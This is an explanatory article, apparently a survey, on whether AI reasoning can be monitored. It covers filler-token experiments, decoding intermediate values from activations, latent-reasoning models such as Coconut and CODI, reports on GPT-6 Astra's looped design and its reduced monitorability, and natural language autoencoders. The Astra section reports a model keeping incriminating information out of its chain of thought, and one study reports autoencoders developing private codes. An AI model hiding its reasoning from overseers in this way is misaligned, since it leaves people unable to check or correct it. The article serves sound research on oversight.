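| Model | Nested sums, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
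| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on the nested sums isn't reliable. Its interface didn't let the researchers write the start of its reply, and in about 90% of cases it wrote out its reasoning despite being told not to. The researchers discarded those replies, and the remaining problems may have been the easier ones. GPT-5.5's interface had the same restriction, so its scores may also be too high.

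The effect of filler depended on the type of filler, the model, the task and the worked examples. Counting helped Opus 4.5 most but had no effect on Qwen3-235B. Random tokens helped Opus 4.5 with nested sums but not with multiplication. Digits of pi made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples, and better when it had ten. These differences suggest that filler does more than give models room to compute, since otherwise any filler should work about equally well.

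Some of these effects have little to do with arithmetic. Lists of animals or fruits cut the multiplication accuracy of the larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, from about 90% to almost zero because it gave very long answers instead of short ones.

### More computation, or something else?

Baherwani and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-235B while it counted variables. Animal names helped it a lot on this task and Fibonacci numbers only a little. They ran the model with Fibonacci numbers but overwrote the activations at the filler positions with activations from the animal run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference in accuracy this restored:

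recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

Overwriting at any tested layer up to layer 30, out of 94, restored more than 90% of the difference. Overwriting at layer 50 restored about half, and overwriting at layer 70 or above restored nothing. The high figures are expected in the lowest layers, where an activation contains little more than the token itself, so overwriting it is almost the same as swapping the filler. The later decline is more informative, because it suggests that by layer 70 the answer position has already received whatever it will use from the filler. Overwriting a single filler position had no meaningful effect, so the useful signal seems to be spread over the whole sequence.

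They also trained probes to predict the right answer from the average activation over the filler. At layer 75, the probe was right 70% of the time for animal names, 55% for Fibonacci numbers and 56% without filler, compared with 20% for guessing. Information about the answer therefore builds up over the animal names, although the probe can't show that the model uses it.

Another experiment suggests that extra computation isn't the only reason filler helps. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without worked examples. Accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary counting filler and 60.7% when the filler positions were blocked from attending to anything before them, including the question. The model couldn't use the blocked positions to work on the question, so nearly all of this small gain must have another source. Filler also moves the answer to a later position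 and changes how the model distributes its attention, and either change might help.

For Opus 4.5, the evidence better fits the explanation that filler allows extra computation. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised its accuracy on multiplication by 8.9 points, but repeating it before the question raised accuracy by only 1.6. The model can attend only to earlier tokens, so it can't work on the question while processing filler that comes before it. The two models may benefit from filler for different reasons.

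### Reading the values behind the dots

If a model does compute something over a row of dots, a reader can't learn what it is from the text. Brauer and colleagues looked for it in the activations of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose questions with definite intermediate values, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" To answer 128, the model has to recall that Mozart died at 35. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 54% to about 72%.

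| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve equations | If a = 51 and b = 2a − 21, what is 3b − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

These gains also depended on the filler's content, position and length. Dots, counting and the alphabet all worked, but on the Mozart type of question, accuracy was about ten points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones. Filler placed before the question didn't help, and the gain shrank when the filler was very long.

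To recover the intermediate values, the researchers applied vocabulary projection at every layer and every filler position. Some tokens score highly whatever the question, so they subtracted each token's average score over many questions. They summed the adjusted scores across the filler positions, kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and had another language model pick out the likely intermediate values. The method needs no training and no list of correct values.

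The best of these language models identified the right values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and the model under study. Without its help, the values were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases. The researchers deleted the true values from the list to check whether the language model was guessing from the type of task. This and a similar check indicated that it was choosing from values in the list.

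The activations also differed between correct and wrong answers. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers correctly, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it got the sum wrong, the two numbers were still there but the correct sum wasn't. For tungsten and carbon, this would mean the model had recalled 74 and 6 but failed to add them. A reader who saw only a row of dots and a wrong answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed to recall the numbers or to add them.

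To test whether the answer depends on what the filler positions hold, the researchers took two questions that added the same number to different facts and copied the cached keys and values at those positions from one run (the donor) into the other. On average, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might write next. With 100 dots, the model switched to the donor's answer in 13% of cases. For the equations, it did so in 6% of cases and changed its answer in some way in 35%. The filler therefore affects the answer but usually doesn't determine it, probably because the answer position can still attend to the question directly.

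The equations also show how silent work differs from written work. In the example in the table, the chain runs from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and 164. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in order of depth, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. The order was the same when the model answered immediately, but with dots the values were spread over many positions. The dots seem to widen a single pass instead of replacing the written steps one by one, as we would expect from the limit on depth. This chain is short enough to fit within the layers anyway.

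The success rates come from tasks designed so that a token or two can name each intermediate value. Silent work on an open-ended question may not break down into values that are so easy to name. The method also recovers 74, 6 and 80 without showing how the model added 74 and 6 to get 80. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 had the same gap between result and method.

### Better prediction, more silent ability

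A broader measure than four-digit multiplication is a model's time horizon without written reasoning. This is roughly how long a person would need to solve the hardest problems the model can solve when it has to answer immediately.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that OpenAI's models can work out more without writing anything readable as the base model, the model produced by pretraining, gets better at predicting text. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability.

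The measure of prediction is log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like", and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Doing this for all N tokens in a text gives:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Log-perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, the negative natural logs of those probabilities are 0.69 and 1.39, and the log-perplexity is their average, 1.04.

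OpenAI has published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This means the probability a model typically gives to the right token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

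Getting better at prediction plausibly makes a model better at working things out silently, because people often write down a result without the steps that led to it. To predict the number after "4,371 × 2,886 =", a model has to do the multiplication before it produces the next token, so pretraining rewards it for calculating silently.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to have more silent ability, meaning they can work out more without writing anything readable. This correlation doesn't establish the cause, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once. But if the relationship holds, the faster fall in log-perplexity means that silent ability is probably growing faster too.

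The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about half an hour on maths problems, well above the trend for earlier GPT models. It warned that this figure may be too high if some of the problems were in the model's training data.

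### How the two claims hold up

The argument from necessity still holds for long enough chains of steps, but it covers fewer tasks than it used to because models can now do more in one pass. Even without more layers, a model can recall results it once had to work out, or do steps in parallel that it used to do in sequence. Korbak and colleagues warned that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models improved.

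Whether a question is hard therefore depends on the model. Written reasoning could add almost nothing to GPT-5.5's accuracy on the nested sums, but Qwen3-235B gets about nine in ten wrong without it. To check whether a chain of thought was necessary, a reader can have the model answer similar questions without one. The test should include filler, because leaving it out would underestimate Opus 4.5 by about ten points. If accuracy collapses, the model probably relied on the written steps. Otherwise, the steps may still have contributed, but the model had another way to reach the answer.

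Readable reasoning also gives a model extra positions, just as dots do, and the model could use them for work that the text doesn't mention. Baherwani and colleagues didn't test ordinary reasoning text as filler, but they tried to train Qwen3-235B to work on one maths problem while writing about another, and it never learned to. This result is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one model on grade-school problems.

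Filler experiments provide less evidence about whether a model tends to write out its reasoning, because they prevent it from doing so even when it otherwise would. The best evidence of this tendency came by accident, when the researchers asked Claude models to produce the counting filler themselves. Opus 4.5 wrote out explicit reasoning in about 60% of its replies and Opus 4.6 in about 90%, although the prompt told them not to. The tendency is evidently strong, at least on problems where writing helps.

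But a model that habitually writes out its steps can still leave out things that mattered, as the hint experiments showed, and training can weaken the habit without making the model any more capable. Korbak and colleagues give the example of penalizing long reasoning, which could teach a model to skip important steps. Developers have a commercial reason to penalize length, because short answers cost less to produce.

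## What can be read when the reasoning steps are vectors instead of words?

In latent reasoning, the reasoning steps are vectors instead of words. Developers are interested in it because one vector can hold far more information than one token, and a few vectors can replace dozens of tokens. Some designs produce no text between the question and the answer, so any account of their steps has to come from the vectors.

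### Three designs

An ordinary model turns its final-layer vector into a token before starting the next pass. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips this step in latent mode. A special marker starts that mode, and the model then uses the final-layer vector from each position directly as the input at the next, for a fixed number of steps. Another marker ends latent mode, and the model writes the answer as usual.

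In Coconut's training, the model first learns to write out every step of a solution. It then learns to replace the first step with vectors and write the rest, then to replace the first two, and so on until no written steps remain.

CODI (2025) runs in almost the same way, except that each vector passes through a small extra network before it becomes the next input. It differs mainly in its training. One model learns to solve problems in words while the latent version learns to solve them with a few vectors, and training pushes the two to have similar activations at one key token. This compresses the written solution without assigning each vector to a particular step.

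Looped transformers still write tokens, but they run the same block of layers several times before each one. If a 32-layer model runs 16 of its layers three times, each token passes through 64 layers. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues described a looped model that can repeat its block any number of times and needs no specialised training data. They argue that it can also capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words.

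As in an ordinary transformer, the weights and the text still fix every internal state in these designs, with a few more conditions.

| Design | What carries a result back to the first layer | What you need to recompute the states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | A written token | Weights and text |
| Coconut | The final-layer vector | Weights, text and number of latent steps |
| CODI | The final-layer vector, after a small network | Weights (including the small network), text and number of latent steps |
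| Looped transformer | A written token, though the vector returns to the start of the block after each loop | Weights, text, number of loops and any random starting values |

Coconut and CODI sample nothing at random during their latent steps, so the question and the weights determine every vector. But latent steps add much more computation between one readable token and the next. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, has 12 layers. With six latent steps, it can perform up to 84 layers of computation in a row before it has to choose a token.

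A looped model with a few loops resembles a deeper ordinary transformer. Normally, results from the last loop can reach the first loop at a later position only through a written token. But some designs save memory by letting early loops read what later loops stored at earlier positions. The chain of hidden steps can then grow with the length of the text, even if each token gets only a few loops.

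### Problems that don't need the vectors

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six latent steps each. They also trained versions that reason in words and versions that answer immediately. They used three datasets. GSM8k-Aug contains arithmetic word problems with lists of expected steps, while PrOntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles about invented categories. For example, if Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, then Tom is a zhorpus.

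| Base model | Type of reasoning | GSM8k-Aug | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | None | 16.8% | 87.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | Words | 41.6% | 99.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-2 Small | Coconut | 33.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | CODI | 42.2% | 95.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 30.1% | 99.8% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Words | 59.4% | 99.6% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 35.7% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
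| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 56.0% | 93.6% | 99.0% |

Before looking for reasoning in the vectors, the researchers checked whether the models needed the vectors to reach their answers. They cut latent mode short by inserting its end marker early, then compared the answer with the one given after all six steps. On the logic puzzles, the latent models rarely needed any of their latent steps, while the models that reason in words needed 47% to 98% of their written ones. On the arithmetic problems, every model needed at least some of its steps.

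Yet on ProsQA, the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small scored 22 points higher than the version that answers immediately. To find out why, the researchers trained models that could answer in all three ways, using the same data for each. Coconut was then exactly as accurate with its latent steps as without them on both sets of logic puzzles, and CODI's two accuracies differed by at most 0.4 points. The original advantage therefore probably came from training on worked solutions.

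The latent steps made little difference to these combined models on arithmetic either. The models scored from 2.4 points worse to 5.9 points better with latent steps than when answering immediately. They scored 3.5 to 29.3 points better when writing out the reasoning than when using latent steps. A model trained only to use latent steps on arithmetic comes to depend on them, but a similar model also trained to answer immediately can often manage without them.

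### Finding 30, 40 and 70

Since only the arithmetic problems required latent steps, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning there. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long does she spend on them? The expected steps are:

10 × 3 = 30

5 × 8 = 40

30 + 40 = 70

The Coconut version of GPT-2 Small answered 70 without writing any steps. The researchers applied vocabulary projection to the final-layer vector at each latent position and listed the ten tokens it favoured most. These numbers were near the top:

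| Vector | Numbers from the expected solution | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 10 | 2nd and 3rd |
| 2 | 30 | 1st |
| 3 | None near the top | – |
| 4 | 5 and 8 | 2nd and 3rd |
| 5 | 40 | 1st |
| 6 | 30 | 2nd |
| 7 | 70 | 1st |

(The model feeds only the first six vectors back in. The seventh is the output of the last latent step.)

The numbers appear in a sensible order, and 30 appears again just before the final addition. But this case is unusually clear, and the lists also contained other numbers, including 20, 44 and 74. To check many problems automatically, the researchers wrote a program that works backwards from the answer. For 70, it looks for 30 and 40 among the top ten tokens of earlier vectors, then for the numbers that produced each of them. It ignores plus and multiplication signs because the vectors rarely contain them.

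For this model, the program found the dataset's expected solution in 54% of correctly answered problems, and either that solution or another valid one in 65%. The figure rose to 93% when the program could take starting numbers, such as 10 and 3, from the question as well as from the vectors. For the other three models, the figures were 65% to 71% when it could use starting numbers from the question, but only 8% to 17% when it had to find them in the vectors.

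The headline range of 65% to 93% therefore depends on counting numbers that appear in the question. Counting them is reasonable because the model can read the question while it works, but it makes the test very easy for one-step problems, where the question and the answer contain nearly every number the program looks for. For longer problems, the program mostly shows that the vectors contain the intermediate results. A reader still has to work out how the model got them, for example by adding 30 and 40, as with the values behind filler tokens.

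The matches are unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers searched for five solutions from unrelated problems with the same number of steps, they found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases.

For wrong answers, the program found a valid solution 24% to 36% of the time, and in those cases an incorrect solution was more prominent in the vectors. Part of the gap between right and wrong answers arises because the program first checks that the correct answer is among the top ten tokens where the model gives its answer. It always is when the model is right, but it was for only 47% to 56% of wrong answers.

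### Checking steps without knowing the solution

Someone using a latent model normally has no expected solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method that proposes steps and tests them by changing the question.

The method takes the highest-ranked whole number from each vector and lists the calculations that could have produced it. In Carmen's puzzle, 40 could be 5 × 8, but it could also be 30 + 10, using an earlier result and a number from the question. To test whether it is 5 × 8, we can change the number of sudokus from 8 to 9. The vector's highest-ranked number should then change to 45 if it came from 5 × 8, or stay at 40 if it came from 30 + 10.

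The researchers make three such changes for each proposed step and count how often the vector changes as predicted. They then work back from the final answer, linking each verified step to the steps that supplied its numbers. They count a solution as verified only if all its steps are verified.

They applied the method to 460 problems in which every number was different and fitted in a single token. For the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small, it found a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when one of the three tests had to succeed, 84% when two did, and 67% when all three did. The share was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Users could therefore treat a missing solution as a sign that an answer is probably wrong. But the method itself causes some of this difference, because a model that gets a problem wrong will probably also miscalculate the changed versions and fail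 the tests.

This is better evidence than finding 40 on a list, because it shows that the vector changes with the numbers in the question as 5 × 8 should. But the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that the model uses the vector to reach 70. Showing that would require changing the vector itself.

### Visible patterns in models without latent reasoning

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues checked whether similar patterns appear in models without latent reasoning. In their most informative comparison, they kept Coconut's training stages but replaced the vectors it feeds back with fixed, learned tokens, which work like filler tokens and pass nothing back to the first layer.

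Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut solves logic puzzles by holding several possible paths in one vector and gradually narrowing them down. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the model with fixed tokens, so feeding vectors back can't be the cause. The pattern reversed in a Coconut model that did feed vectors back but whose training sometimes jumped to a different stage. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the path that ranks first after the first latent step is the model's final answer, so there may be little left to search.

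The arithmetic results were similar, with intermediate values appearing more often in the model with fixed tokens than in CODI. Finding these values therefore isn't evidence for a special way of reasoning in vectors. They may still reflect useful arithmetic, since a model can do that at filler positions too.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent steps, or the fixed tokens that replaced them, from GPT-2 Small models and measured accuracy again.

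| Model | Logic puzzles, with → without | Arithmetic, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Coconut, mixed training stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |

The model trained with mixed stages did better at arithmetic without its latent steps, perhaps because its training also taught it to solve problems with fewer of them. Its vectors still showed some of the same readable patterns as CODI's, so vectors can contain readable patterns even when the model would do better without the vectors.

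In another experiment, they ran a model on one question and saved its activations, then ran it on a second question with a different answer. During the second run they restored some of the saved activations and measured how far the output moved back towards the first answer:

recovery = 1 − (distance after restoring / distance before restoring)

If the distance between the two sets of output probabilities falls from 2.0 to 0.5, recovery is 0.75. On the logic puzzles, restoring the latent positions had almost no effect. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent positions together had a stronger effect than restoring the question's positions, for both Coconut and CODI.

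Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent steps are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Their experiments support this as a warning about visible patterns. But the experiments also show that the vectors strongly affect answers in arithmetic, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found readable steps. It is still uncertain whether the readable part of each vector is the part that affects the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite one relevant experiment, in which Cywiński and colleagues studied the CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B. In three-step problems, the third and fifth latent vectors stored the first two results, and interventions confirmed that the model's answers depended on them.

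### How influence moves between latent steps

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Li, Bai and colleagues replaced one latent vector at a time with zeros in models of up to 4 billion parameters. For several of the models, this changed about 10% to 20% of answers on arithmetic problems, or more, but it mostly changed fewer than 10% on questions about everyday knowledge. Some steps mattered much more than others, and stronger base models were less sensitive.

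They also measured how a change to one step affected the answer the model would give at each later step. In models that reason in words, each step mainly affected the next one. In latent models, influence often skipped steps, especially in Coconut, where early vectors often affected the last one directly.

This makes it risky to read a list of decoded vectors as a story in which each line leads to the next, though the decoded numbers may still be correct. In Carmen's puzzle, the model needs 30 for the final sum but not to work out 5 × 8, so we expect the influence of the 30 to skip the vectors in between.

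Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested Coconut in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They swapped latent vectors between different exam questions, then did the same with written chains of thought. Swapping the written reasoning reduced accuracy by 19 to 50 points, while swapping the latent vectors never reduced it by more than 3.4 points and changed only 8% to 23% of answers.

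The researchers describe the vectors as placeholders, which fits these results but may not apply to Coconut in general. They trained the models on PrOntoQA, where latent steps are usually unnecessary, and then tested them on exam questions that mostly require recall. The models may never have learned to store anything important in the vectors. The experiment shows that latent reasoning can be empty in a larger model, but it doesn't show what the vectors would contain if the model needed them.

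### Small models trained on written solutions

The clearest readable steps come from small models that learned from written solutions to school arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this training may explain their encouraging results. Coconut and CODI both learn to replace or imitate text, so it's not surprising that their vectors contain numbers from that text. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, without written steps to copy, would be less likely to use vectors that resemble tokens.

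The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to read. Moving from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.2-1B reduced the share of verified solutions by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut but changed it by no more than 8 for CODI. The larger CODI model was still harder to read in another way. It took the top 5,000 tokens to account for 90% of the probability in a vector's projection, whereas the top ten were usually enough in the other three models. Two base models are too few to show a trend, particularly since they differ in more than size.

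The vectors may also be harder to read when a problem is longer. Liang and Pan, whose work the paper summarises, found that CODI stores intermediate results when a problem has one or two dependent steps, but leaves out the middle results when there are more steps. A study of Geiping and colleagues' looped model found that vocabulary projection became less meaningful as the number of loops grew, with little evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

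How a model is trained also seems to affect how it reasons. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a study by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues in which models trained from scratch to reason in vectors explored several paths through ProsQA at once, but existing language models that were later trained to reason in vectors did not. So the models that make the best use of vectors may be the ones whose reasoning is least like written reasoning, and a single list of steps would describe it poorly.

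Better tools could help, but they face the same objection as vocabulary projection. Aswal and colleagues cite work by Bhatia, Blank and Nanda in which the J-lens suggested that a model was using a particular strategy, but interventions didn't support that interpretation.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-6 Astra

These latent models are all research models. On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI was using a looped design in a commercial model, the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Kahn (2026) writes that looping applies to only part of the model (*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"*).

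OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that the company would share more about the architecture later. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which would confirm that Astra uses looping. Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* on 9 September, after the model's release.

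OpenAI was much more direct about how well people can follow Astra's reasoning. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its reasoning can less reliably tell what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to record incriminating information. It found no evidence that Astra hid coded reasoning within ordinary text. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

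The safety overview doesn't mention looping. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three other reasons why written reasoning is becoming less reliable. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from training pressure. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability and now works at OpenAI, also attributed the decrease in reliability to greater intelligence and not to changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo.

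### What worries researchers about looping

Some researchers reacted strongly to the first report. Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had recently relied on written reasoning to understand a serious incident involving OpenAI's models.

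Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra than about what might follow. If looping makes models cheaper to run, competitors may adopt it and add more loops. Adding loops doesn't require new layers, so a company could move gradually from a slightly deeper model to one that writes down very little of its reasoning.

The reported design differs from Coconut and CODI because Astra still writes a chain of thought, so any loops would add hidden work between its words without replacing them. If the loops work only within each token, running a 32-layer model twice would roughly double its opaque serial depth, from 2,624 operations to 5,248 by the earlier rule of thumb, which is about the same as an ordinary 64-layer model. Pachocki's figure would be reassuring in that case. It would be less reassuring if early loops can read what later loops stored for previous tokens,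 unless OpenAI counted depth across the whole text.

Even with a reliable figure for depth, we couldn't infer how much Astra can work out silently, because better pretraining can increase this ability without adding layers. Pachocki's account therefore fits OpenAI's measurements, but looping may also contribute, since changes to architecture can help too. To separate the effects of pretraining and looping, someone would have to compare models that differ only in the number of loops.

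Outsiders can't make that comparison without more information. Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies regularly report how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, with external verification, and suggests opaque serial depth as one measure. Pachocki had already supported a similar principle. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning.

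## Can a model's internal states be translated into text?

Vocabulary projection describes an activation only in single tokens, so it can't express ideas that take a phrase or a sentence, such as that the user is probably a nurse or that the next line of a poem should end in "rabbit". Since 2024, researchers have used language models to describe activations in sentences. Anyone can read these descriptions, but a language model can write a plausible one even when it has extracted nothing from the activation.

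### From tokens to sentences

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, gets a model to describe an activation without extra training. The researcher takes the activation from one prompt and inserts it into another, such as "The name of the city is", which the model then continues. This can work because the model already uses such vectors in its own layers. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual test inserts the activation at each layer in turn and counts as a success if any output contains the correct answer, so a model with 32 layers gets 32 chances to produce it.

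LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the describing model on questions with known answers. For example, researchers save a model's activations during a conversation in which they have told it to talk like a pirate. They train the describing model to answer "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations, and they know the right answer because they wrote the instruction.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could answer any question about activations. The prompt for such an oracle contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The software scales each activation to a suitable length and adds it to the oracle's residual stream at the matching placeholder. They trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some asked about hidden instructions, as in LatentQA, and others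 asked yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest asked for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, a task that needs no labels because any text supplies the answers.

In the hardest test, the oracle had to identify a secret word. Researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B to help a user guess a word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle had been trained only on the original Gemma's activations, and the word didn't appear in the prompts. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

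An oracle also answers when it has little to go on, because it was never trained to express uncertainty. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. For a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The question can also suggest the answer. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle may answer yes just because that is a sensible guess.

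### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed the *natural language autoencoder*, a method that needs no questions or known answers. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. In this method, the input is an activation and the compressed form is English text.

The method has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token's embedding. It writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in total. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description, then applies a learned adjustment to its own activation at the last token to estimate the original activation.

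If the verbalizer describes activation h with text z, and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, where m is the mean of all the activations:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor estimates them as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each squared error is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. A reconstructor that always gave the mean, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

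The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring each estimate closer to the original activation. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning instead, because the error can't pass back through a choice of words. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on example descriptions. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6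 and 0.8 for the autoencoders of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

### Why the text is readable but needn't be true

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable English. Training could produce a code in which "teapot" stands for a legal document, and reconstruction would be just as good. In early experiments without the warm start, the descriptions in some runs became garbled even as the FVE rose. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour helps preserve it. Even so, writing quality declined steadily during training.

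The researchers tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text. Other systems may behave differently. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes whose contents were fully known. In all five standard runs, the autoencoders developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording.

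A description can also achieve a low loss without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description only has to pick out the right activation. They imagine one that links an activation to words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the loss only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

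*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes work by Zhang and Turner, who deliberately first trained an autoencoder for a small Qwen model on implausible descriptions. After reinforcement learning, its fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normal autoencoder. But a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. The normal autoencoder's figure had been 21% before reinforcement learning, so its descriptions became less plausible as its reconstruction improved.

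### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Since a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is correct, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested individual descriptions in other ways. One test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit several times.

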